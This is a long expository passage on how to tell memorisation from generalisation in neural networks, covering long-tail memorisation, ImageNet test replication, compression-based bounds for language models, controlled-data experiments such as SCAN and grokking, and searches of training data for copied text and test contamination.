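The memorisation value is close to 0 for an ordinary photograph of a sparrow, because other sparrow photographs would have led to the same answer. It may be close to 1 for the only photograph of a rare species. Averaged over all examples, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on examples outside the training set, so the average memorisation value equals the expected generalisation gap. If the small Inception network's result on real labels is typical, its average value was about 0.14. The average was about 0.4 for the Inception network on ImageNet without regularisation, which had a training accuracy of 99.53% and a test accuracy of 59.80%. These networks evidently memorised a good deal, but they also did far better than guessing on new pictures.

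Feldman argues that models had to memorise rare examples to predict well on new samples. Real data have a long tail, meaning that each category contains a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. In a dataset of *n* examples, many kinds will occur exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly ever turn up again, so storing their labels is useless. Others make up roughly one case in *n*, so they are likely to turn up again, and a stored label will then help. A learner can't tell from a single example which sort it has, so it has to memorise them all to get the useful ones right.

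Failing to fit rare examples can raise error substantially. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples does about 7 percentage points worse. The same reasoning explains why memorising labels can reduce error even when some are wrong. Most labels are right, and nothing else in the data reveals which rare examples are mislabelled.

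Some evidence for this comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that strictly limit the influence of any one example and so prevent memorisation. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But private training also adds random noise, which could itself lower accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind extend to more typical datasets.

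The argument also depends on rare cases being unpredictable from the rest of the data. The species of a rare bird may be unpredictable in this way, but the answer to 17 × 23 follows from the rules of multiplication, however rarely it appears. Where no such rule exists, a model can generalise by memorising. For example, it may recognise a new photograph of a rare bird because it stored the label of an old one. This counts as generalisation under the new-sample standard but not under the new-problem standard. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of rare features.

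### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost a decade and keeping the designs that scored well. This broke the rule against using test data to choose a model. Many people therefore suspected that part of the apparent progress came from fitting those particular test images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested generalisation by building new test sets, following the original methods as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students on the team replaced the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. As in the original project, they hired workers on Amazon's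 Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed a given object.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the oldest neural network in that comparison, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain drops of this size. For 10,000 test items, an exact calculation gives a 95% margin of error of at most one point, slightly tighter than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

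Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of the models hardly changed on the new tests. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If reuse of the test set had caused the drop in accuracy, later models should have dropped most, since their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from, and gains on the old test would have shrunk or vanished on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They acknowledged that reuse could still have contributed about the same amount to every model's drop, which they could not have detected by comparing the models.

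*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes three versions of a new ImageNet test, built from the same pool of photographs to see how much small choices mattered. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a photograph as an example of its category. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
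|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for each photograph | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, yet accuracy on them differed by 14 points, about the same as the range across all the ImageNet networks after AlexNet. It is puzzling, however, that the new photographs in the first row were so much harder for the models if workers picked them as often as the old ones.

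Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the match was faulty. They compare the problem to tossing fair coins and coins that always land heads ten times each. Any fair coin that happens to land heads every time has the same record as the rigged ones. Similarly, about ten workers had judged each photograph, so some of the many unclear photographs in the Flickr pool got a high score by luck. With forty workers per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues attributed all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy to the difference in selection frequency.

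Test-set reuse may explain some of the remaining 3.6 points, but the main problem was the assumption that the samples shared a source. A careful team with the original instructions couldn't reproduce the source exactly, and a difference too small for them to notice lowered the best models' scores by the equivalent of years of apparent progress. If such a small difference can matter this much, a high score under the new-sample standard is poor evidence about cases that differ in an obvious way. Researchers study those cases by changing the source deliberately.

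### Guarantees for language models

Language models made the classical bounds look even worse, since they have billions of parameters. Researchers who still wanted a guarantee based on training data turned to compression. In the counting argument above, each of the *M* models gets an equal share of the accepted probability of failure. The shares can be unequal, provided that someone fixes them before seeing the data, and a model with a short description can get a larger share. If the trained model compresses to *C* bits, then, leaving out a small term,

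true error ≤ training error + √((*C* · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*))

where *m* is the number of training examples. This avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues exposed, because *C* depends on what the network has learned. A network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. The formula then gives a margin of more than 100 points, as it should, since the network has learned nothing of use. If a network fits real labels and compresses to much less, the margin can be small.

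Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first such bounds for language models that are better than guessing. They treated each document as one example, because the formula needs independent draws and words within a document are not independent. There are far fewer documents than words, so the model had to be extremely compressible. They trained a version of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, in which only a limited set of numbers could change. They could guarantee that this model's first choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. However, the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. For the normally trained GPT-2, which wrote reasonable sentences, the bound was no better than guessing.

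Lotfi and colleagues describe the bounds as mathematical proof that language models can generalise beyond their training samples, and argue that larger models do so better. The second claim rests on thin evidence. From 124 million to 849 million parameters, the bound on the average loss improved only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits per token, while the bound on the error rate went from 96.41% to 96.51%. (The loss in bits is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, and guessing costs 15.62.)

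Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) published much tighter bounds in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They took the tokens in order and compared the loss on each with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences average out over a long text even though the tokens depend on each other, so every token can count as an example. They applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with each parameter rounded to 2 bits, using a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

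| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error of first choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The larger model predicts text better but has the worse guarantee. Its size adds about 20 points to the formula's bound on its error rate, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

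These bounds rule out some explanations. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model is under 2 gigabytes, so it can't contain 1.2 trillion tokens word for word. Lotfi and colleagues also calculated bounds for *n*-gram-style models, which store statistics about the preceding words. The best bound, 10.5 bits, came from using one word of context. Longer contexts gave worse bounds because the tables grew so quickly. GPT-2 reached 7.6 bits on the same text, so word-pair statistics can't account for its result. A model could still have stored particular passages.

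The move from documents to tokens also changed what the guarantee covers. It now applies to new draws of the next token after contexts in the data, not to new contexts. If the data contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", the guarantee concerns how well the model would predict "kitchen" or "garden" in place of "bedroom". Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so repeating the training text would not be enough. They also found that, across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. Any two measures that improve with model size will correlate, so this is weaker support than it looks.

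Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same gap for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. In their example with typical values, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), random guessing gives a loss of about 11, and the gap is at most about 1.8. This guarantees a loss far below that of guessing, but the bound is still loose, since observed gaps are extremely small. They argue that the bound shrinks as models grow, because larger models' losses vary less from token to token and rounding their parameters causes less error. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a better compression method and reports bounds that improve with model size even when the amount of training text stays the same.

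Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind would be a poor guide to how a model performs on new kinds of problem. Suppose that one token in a million on the web belongs to a solution unlike anything in the training data. A model could get all of these tokens wrong and its overall error rate would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points, while the bound for the smaller LLaMA model allows an error rate of up to 47.5%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues listed generalisation beyond the training distribution as future work.

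*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to Sutskever's example of competition mathematics. It covers models trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its method takes the earlier model as given and measures only the information needed to describe how the further training changed the parameters. This makes the bound tighter, but the measure leaves out anything the earlier model had already stored from the web. A model could therefore have a good guarantee on new problems from the same source even if it solves them by recalling solutions from a forum.

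## Experiments in which the training data are controlled

All of these guarantees depend on test cases coming from the same source as the training data. To find out what a model does with other cases, researchers can write the training data themselves, leave out one kind of case, and test the model on that kind. Because they know everything the model has seen, they can say how a test item is new. The choice of what to leave out goes back to an argument about the human mind that predates deep learning.

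### Recombining familiar parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book doesn't have it. He may know how to ask for the station but not for the bank, because he learned each phrase separately.

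Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that the mind builds thoughts out of parts according to rules. Anyone who has the parts and the rule needed to form "John loves the girl" can also form "the girl loves John". They accepted that a neural network could learn to handle both sentences, but objected that it could just as well learn to handle only one, so networks don't explain why people always manage both. They expected that any network that was bound to be systematic would work by implementing symbols and rules, which would then be the real explanation.

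They ran no experiments, but their argument suggests one, which is to train a network on some sentences and test it on recombinations. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, tried simple cases of this kind in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). In one of them, networks learned to copy binary numbers, but every number in training was even and so ended in 0. With four digits, the task looks like this:

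- 0110 → 0110
- 1010 → 1010
- 1100 → 1100
- 1111 → ?

People answer 1111. The networks tended to answer 1110.

The reason lies in the training algorithm. After each example, it changes the weight of a connection between an input and an output by roughly

change in weight = learning rate × error at the output × value of the input

The last input digit is always 0 during training, so the weights on its connections never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0 during training, so the network learns to produce 0 there regardless of the input. It learns to copy the other three digits with separate weights, and what it learns from them does not transfer to the fourth.

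Marcus described inputs ending in 1 as outside the training space, because the networks had been trained only on inputs ending in 0. If 0110 had been missing from the training data, the networks could still have copied it, since each of its digits had appeared in the same position in other examples. Copying either kind of input correctly would count as generalisation, but the networks failed only on those ending in 1.

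The rules "copy the number" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit Marcus's training examples equally well, so it is not obvious that the networks made a mistake in learning the second, although people prefer the first. Researchers call a learner's preference among rules that fit the data equally well its inductive bias. Marcus's experiment shows that these networks had a different bias from people, and many later experiments with controlled data are ambiguous in the same way.

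### SCAN and its successor

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni brought the question to modern networks in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They made up a small language, SCAN, whose 20,910 commands translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and walk left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK. They trained sequence-to-sequence networks on some of the commands and tested them on others. The table gives the best accuracy on each test.

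| What the training data left out | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks saw "jump" on its own many times, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other commands with the remaining verbs. They then failed on commands like "jump twice", although a person who learns a new verb can use it with "twice" at once. The networks did much better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so they had practised producing it within longer sequences, whereas they had only produced JUMP as a complete answer.

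The score of 99.8% is a success under the new-sample standard. It shows that the networks had done more than store whole commands, because no test command was in the training data. But four-fifths of all commands were available for training, so nearly every test command closely resembled some of the training commands, and the "jump" test shows how much the networks depended on that resemblance. Anyone who had seen only the result on the random split would probably have concluded that the networks had learned the grammar.

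The test on longer commands measures productivity, the ability to handle longer sequences than those in training. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, distinguish this from systematicity. They consider length a poor measure of difficulty, because a long row of repeated letters may be trivial while a short logic puzzle takes many steps. They propose testing models on problems whose solutions are more complex than any in training. For example, a model that has learned to read I, V and X might have to read LXXXIX, which requires combining the symbols by rules.

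Samiei and colleagues argue that more training data alone can't solve this problem, because one can always think of a test item with a more complex solution. No training set can therefore cover every case, but a model might still learn a general rule from a limited set of cases, as people do with Roman numerals.

Lake and Baroni later found a way to pass the "jump" test with a standard network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a long series of small tasks. In the version for SCAN, each task shuffled the meanings of the words, so "jump" might mean walk in one task and look in the next. The network received a few examples of the current meanings and had to use them to answer new commands. Memorising what "jump" means therefore didn't help, and the network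 had to learn how to use a word from an example. The trained network got less than 1% of the commands in the "jump" test wrong, but it still failed on outputs longer than those it had practised.

This weakens the claim that neural networks need built-in symbols to be systematic. It also changes what the test measures, because the network had practised thousands of tasks that required it to recombine words, and the "jump" test was now close to a new example of the same kind of task. Lake and Baroni suggest that people may also acquire the ability through practice. When they gave 25 people a similar task with invented words, about 81% of the answers matched the rules, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of people who never fail to recombine what they know is somewhat idealised.

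### Chain-of-thought reasoning on letter puzzles

Current language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* whether these steps work only on problems that resemble the training data. They trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to four-letter strings. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write the intermediate step NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

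The models answered every question correctly when the test used the same combination of operations as the training data. In one experiment, the training data contained three of the four possible pairs (F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice), and the test asked for F1 twice. The share of fully correct solutions fell from 100% to 0.01%. The models typically got the first step right and then continued as in the most similar training examples. One model had only practised F1 followed by F2. When told to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because moving a letter 13 places in the alphabet twice brings it back to where it started.

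Changes of length had the same effect. Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the strings with two, three, five or six letters right, and tended to add or drop letters until the answer had the familiar length. The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the questions, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of them. (Replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol removes information that the answer depends on, so some of this drop was probably unavoidable.)

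One of the failures closely resembles the one in Marcus's paper, twenty-seven years earlier, because the network again learned a rule only for the values in its training data. A model trained on strings of the letters A to M was given the string NNNQ and had to apply F2 first. F2 moves a letter to the end, whichever letter it is, but the model output AACE instead of NNQN.

Sometimes the models reached correct answers by incorrect steps. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order could answer questions about the other while writing out the wrong intermediate string. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues added string reversal, an operation for which the order does matter. A model trained on F2 followed by the reversal then got 0% on the reversal followed by F2. Checking only final answers on F1 and F2 would have meant counting some of the earlier successes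 as generalisation to a new order.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the models are far too small to support conclusions about reasoning. He puts their size at about 600,000 parameters and doubts that the results carry over to models with a billion or more. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two much larger existing models by training them further on the letter puzzles. The table gives the share of fully correct solutions after training on only one number of steps and one format.

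| Test | LLaMA 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of puzzle as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of symbols changed | 32.30% | 9.96% |

These results answer the objection about size itself. They don't settle whether large models reason only within their training distribution, because fine-tuning can also narrow what a model does. The two models were fine-tuned on about three million examples of one kind of puzzle (24,000 steps with 128 examples each). A model that always performs two operations after that may do so because it has learned that the exercise calls for two.

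Goedecke has a better objection when he says that the puzzles call for computation, not reasoning.

Reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another, while a letter puzzle has a single fixed procedure. He also points out that the study does not compare the models with people, who rely on templates too and do badly outside their own fields.

Some of the tests were also impossible to pass. In the hardest condition, the test required F1, but the training data contained only F2 and no information about what F1 does, so any learner would score 0%. Where the training data contained a single combination, the labels F1 and F2 never varied, so a model could fit the data without learning to read them.

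Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on test error that rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. This supports their conclusion less than it may seem to, because a model that had learned the right rule could make no errors on a very distant test distribution without contradicting the bound.

### More varied data and the switch to a rule

Whether the data or the network is to blame for such failures is a question that experimenters can test by varying one and holding the other fixed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, did this with two patterns, ABA and ABB. The model sees one example of a pattern and then has to complete another:

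- fox lamp fox, chair river → chair
- fox lamp lamp, chair river → river

The experiments used arbitrary symbols instead of English words. Marcus and colleagues had used the same patterns with seven-month-old infants in 1999. After hearing two minutes of syllables such as "ga ti ga", the infants reacted differently to new syllables depending on whether they followed the pattern.

Li and Webb made a shortcut available by giving words fixed roles in training. If "fox" only ever appears as A and "lamp" only as B, a model can tell the pattern from the third word without comparing it with the first two. They reversed the roles in the test, so that "lamp" appeared as A and "fox" as B. The shortcut then gave the wrong answer every time, while the rule still worked.

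Models trained with only 100 words, each always in the same role, did almost perfectly on ordinary new examples but failed when the roles were reversed. Models trained with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every word had a fixed role in training. A likely reason is that the shortcut requires learning each word's role separately, which is easy for 100 words but hard for 10,000. Comparing words is equally difficult for any vocabulary size.

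The researchers also changed the models' internal activity to check what the models had learned. They averaged the activity at the third word separately over many ABA examples and many ABB examples, then replaced one average with the other while the model answered a new question. If the model represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should flip to the one the other pattern requires. When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the answer flipped in 0% of cases with 50 words, 5% with 100 words and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 words from 5% to 95%.

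Accuracy on fresh examples was high in all of these models, so the new-sample standard could not have distinguished between them. With further training, the share of flipped answers in the small-vocabulary models rose sharply, long after their accuracy had levelled off. This suggests that they had replaced a statistical shortcut with the rule.

Making the model larger didn't help here. With 50 words, a model of 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, while one of about half a million had 96%. The larger model learned the rule only after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had taken to solve the task. Li and Webb think the small model lacked the capacity for the shortcut. The design of the network didn't matter much either, as a plain network without attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate words to each other, also learned the rule. This counts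 against the view that a network needs special machinery for symbols, although every word in the tests had occurred in training.

These results suggest that the letter-puzzle models failed at least partly because their training data had so little variety. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they arranged the training text so that it exposed a model to a range of lengths, and the model did better on unfamiliar lengths. But neither study trained a model on hundreds of letter operations, which would test the explanation directly.

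### Telling a stored table from an algorithm

The late change in Li and Webb's models resembles grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on part of each of several tables of arithmetic with remainders and tested them on the rest. One network, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do equally well on the other half. For most of that time, it looked like a network that had memorised its training data and would never generalise.

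In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. Their network added two numbers modulo 113, which means the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

The network turned out to treat numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face. It represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of 2π*ka*/113 for a few values of *k*, and combines two numbers using the standard trigonometric identities for sums of angles. It then scores each possible answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

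cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For 100 + 20 and *c* = 7, the expression in brackets is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. Every other *c* gives a lower value. With a single *k*, the closest wrong answer would still score 0.998, so it helps to add terms for several values of *k*. The network used five values.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. The network did worse than guessing without the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed everything else. A table of stored answers would not depend on five particular frequencies in this way. The researchers also tracked the network during training. It first memorised its training pairs, then gradually built the algorithm while keeping the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Test accuracy rose suddenly only at the end,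 although the algorithm had been developing for thousands of steps.

This is stronger evidence than a test score, because it shows how the network produces its answers and therefore why it gets unseen pairs right. The evidence is still limited to 113 numbers, all of which had occurred in training. Researchers have since found similar mechanisms in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a type of network that generates images. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model that uses one addition circuit both for numbers and for variables that stand for them.

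Large language models are harder to classify. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, then converts 14 into February. They had expected it to count round a circle of twelve months, because it represents the months in a circle.

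When the researchers copied the relevant internal activity from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114). Just 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Separate tables of answers for each kind of question would not share parts in this way.

Yet the model doesn't have a reliable method for the whole task. Within one cycle, it correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". The model also failed at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24. Even when it gave the wrong month, its internal activity often contained the right sum. It had apparently learned a general method of adding and a much less reliable way of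 turning the result into a month.

The adding itself may not be a single neat algorithm either. Earlier work found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder, and the model combines many such partial clues into an answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that in three Llama models, a core set of these neurons was the same for bare sums, word problems and computer code. When a model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the first format to the second corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. A model can therefore apply a skill to new wording without an algorithm as tidy as Nanda's, and without having stored the individual answers.

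### From controlled data to the web

Controlled training is useful for showing what networks can learn and what causes a result. A single network that learns a rule refutes the claim that networks can only store examples. If two groups of models differ only in vocabulary size, then vocabulary size explains the difference in their results. Researchers outside the company cannot establish such a cause by experimenting on a finished commercial model, because they cannot change its training data and train it again.

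Experiments with controlled training data can't show how often a model trained on the web relies on rules or on shortcuts. The models that scored 0.01% on a new combination of two letter operations had been trained on at most three combinations. The web contains an enormous variety of combinations, which may push a model towards general rules, but it also contains many repeated ones, for which a shortcut works well. The same model may use a rule in one area and a shortcut in another, as Llama seems to do within a single question about months.

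Fine-tuning a web-trained model on a known set of examples gives researchers partial control over its training data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether success on one kind of unfamiliar test predicts success on another. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on small samples from one of two standard datasets. They then tested each model on seven other datasets, including some designed to expose shortcuts.

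The models usually did well on some of the seven and badly on others. The largest OPT model, after training on one of the two standard datasets, scored 86.0% on the other but 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with very similar wording, where guessing gives 50%.

Scores on different tests might rise together simply because a model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured all the scores repeatedly during fine-tuning and calculated the usual score on each unfamiliar test for a given score on the familiar one. For example, if a model usually gets 70% on an unfamiliar test when it gets 90% on the familiar one, but at one point in training gets 75%, the familiar score doesn't explain the extra 5 points. The researchers then checked whether these unexplained differences rose and fell together across pairs of unfamiliar tests.

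The correlations between tests followed no consistent pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations didn't become stronger with model size. Part of the inconsistency may be noise, because several models scored close to 50% on some tests, and small differences near the level of guessing mean little. The study also covers only one task. Even so, its results are a good reason not to conclude from one unfamiliar test that a model does or doesn't generalise out of distribution.

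Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had been trained on the seven test sets before fine-tuning. Statistical checks for contamination were inconclusive in most cases. OLMo 2's training data are public and can in principle be searched, but this proved harder than they had expected because of the collection's size.

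## Searching training data for copied text

Researchers can search a model's training data if the developers have published it. The simplest search looks for exact wording. It applies the new-wording standard, which Sutskever associated with n-gram models, to neural networks that write pages of fluent text. Researchers can search for text from a model's output, to see how much of it the model could have copied, or for a test question, to see whether the model could have been trained on it.

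### How much generated text is new

The usual measure of copying is n-gram novelty, the share of *n*-word sequences in a text that never occur in the training data. The table gives the novelty of "John read a book" when the training data consists of the three sentences from Chen and Goodman's example: "She read a book by Cher", "John read Moby Dick" and "Mary read a different book".

| *n* | Runs in the sentence | Runs also in the training data | Novelty |
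|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | John read, read a, a book | All three | 0% |
| 3 | John read a, read a book | Only "read a book" | 50% |
| 4 | John read a book | None | 100% |

Novelty rises with *n* for any text, because a long run is new whenever any part of it is new. High novelty for long runs therefore means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the novelty of human writing that was not in the training data.

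R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2 and three other neural models in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021). The models' text was less novel than the human text for very short runs but at least as novel for longer ones, so the models probably weren't mostly repeating whole sentences. They did sometimes repeat them, and a few of the copied passages were over 1,000 words long.

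William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar found almost the reverse in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), which studied Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The models' text was more novel than human text for *n* up to 4 and less novel for larger *n*. Novelty also fell as models grew, which may explain part of the disagreement about longer runs, since the largest Pythia models have several times as many parameters as GPT-2. It fell too when the models were limited to the most probable next words, so the same model can look more or less original depending on this setting.

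Ximing Lu and colleagues combined several lengths into one score, the Creativity Index, in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024). Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, define it in two steps:

- coverage at length *L* = share of a text's words that lie in a matching run of at least *L* words
- Creativity Index = sum of (1 − coverage) over a range of values of *L*

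For "John read a book", the coverage is 1 at length 2, 3/4 at length 3 and 0 at length 4. The index adds up the uncovered shares, so over these lengths it is 0 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.25. Lu and colleagues compared texts with a large collection from the web and found that those by professional writers scored 66.2% higher on average than those by language models. This agrees with Merrill's result for longer runs.

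None of these scores measures the quality of the new text. Before Chomsky published it, the nonsense string "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" would have scored very well because it was new. McCoy and colleagues therefore read GPT-2's new text themselves. They found that its grammar was usually right but that it fairly often made no sense, for example because it contradicted itself.

### Searching trillions of words

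A program can't read through terabytes of text for every phrase, so it needs an index. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "read a book" are then next to each other in the list, and the program can find them the way people find a word in a dictionary.

Such indexes used to take up far more space than the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Infini-gram mini* that the index Merrill and colleagues built was 29 times the size of the Pile. Xu and colleagues used a compressed index from genetics research that is only 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine.

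*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that applies this kind of search to a model's answers. For each word in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that starts there and also occurs in the training data, then drops runs that lie inside longer ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Céline Dion, in which the matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". It says the process identifies memorised content, but that claim is too strong. The matches show that the wording was available to the model in training, but there are few ways to report that a singer won a contest in 1988, and a person who had never read those documents might well use the same words.

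Exact search also misses copies with small changes. Programmers can rename every variable in a program without affecting what it does, and each new name interrupts a match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on renamed code when the snippets were 7 tokens long, because a snippet that short rarely contains a renamed variable. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace broke the code into short fragments that occur in many documents, and the true source no longer came first in its results.

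### Filters for test questions

Developers use similar searches to check test questions for contamination. OpenAI searched GPT-2's training data for eight-word runs from common test sets and found an average of 3.2% of them, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024).

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in the tests. They planned to delete each match and the 200 characters around it. They would keep runs found in more than ten documents, since most of those runs were common phrases or legal boilerplate. However, a bug left books and other long documents unfiltered, and training the model again would have cost too much. They instead removed the matching questions from the tests and compared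 GPT-3's score on the "clean" questions with its score on all of them.

Most scores hardly changed, although the filter flagged over half of the questions in a quarter of the test sets. Many of the matches the researchers inspected were harmless. In three reading tests, the filter flagged more than 90% of the questions because the passages were in the training data, but none of the matches they inspected contained the questions and answers. In a test of unscrambling reversed words, the matches were mostly palindromes such as "kayak". In the Winograd test, however, 132 of the puzzles were in the training data in a different format.

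The comparison assumes that clean questions are as hard as the rest, which isn't always true. On QuAC, one of the reading tests, GPT-3 scored 44.3 overall and 54.1 on the clean questions, but only 38 of the 7,353 questions were clean. On DROP, another reading test, it scored 36.5 overall and 29.5 on the clean questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it scored 3 points lower on the clean questions. The gap was similar for a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the clean questions were harder. They could not prove this, and marked the result with an asterisk.

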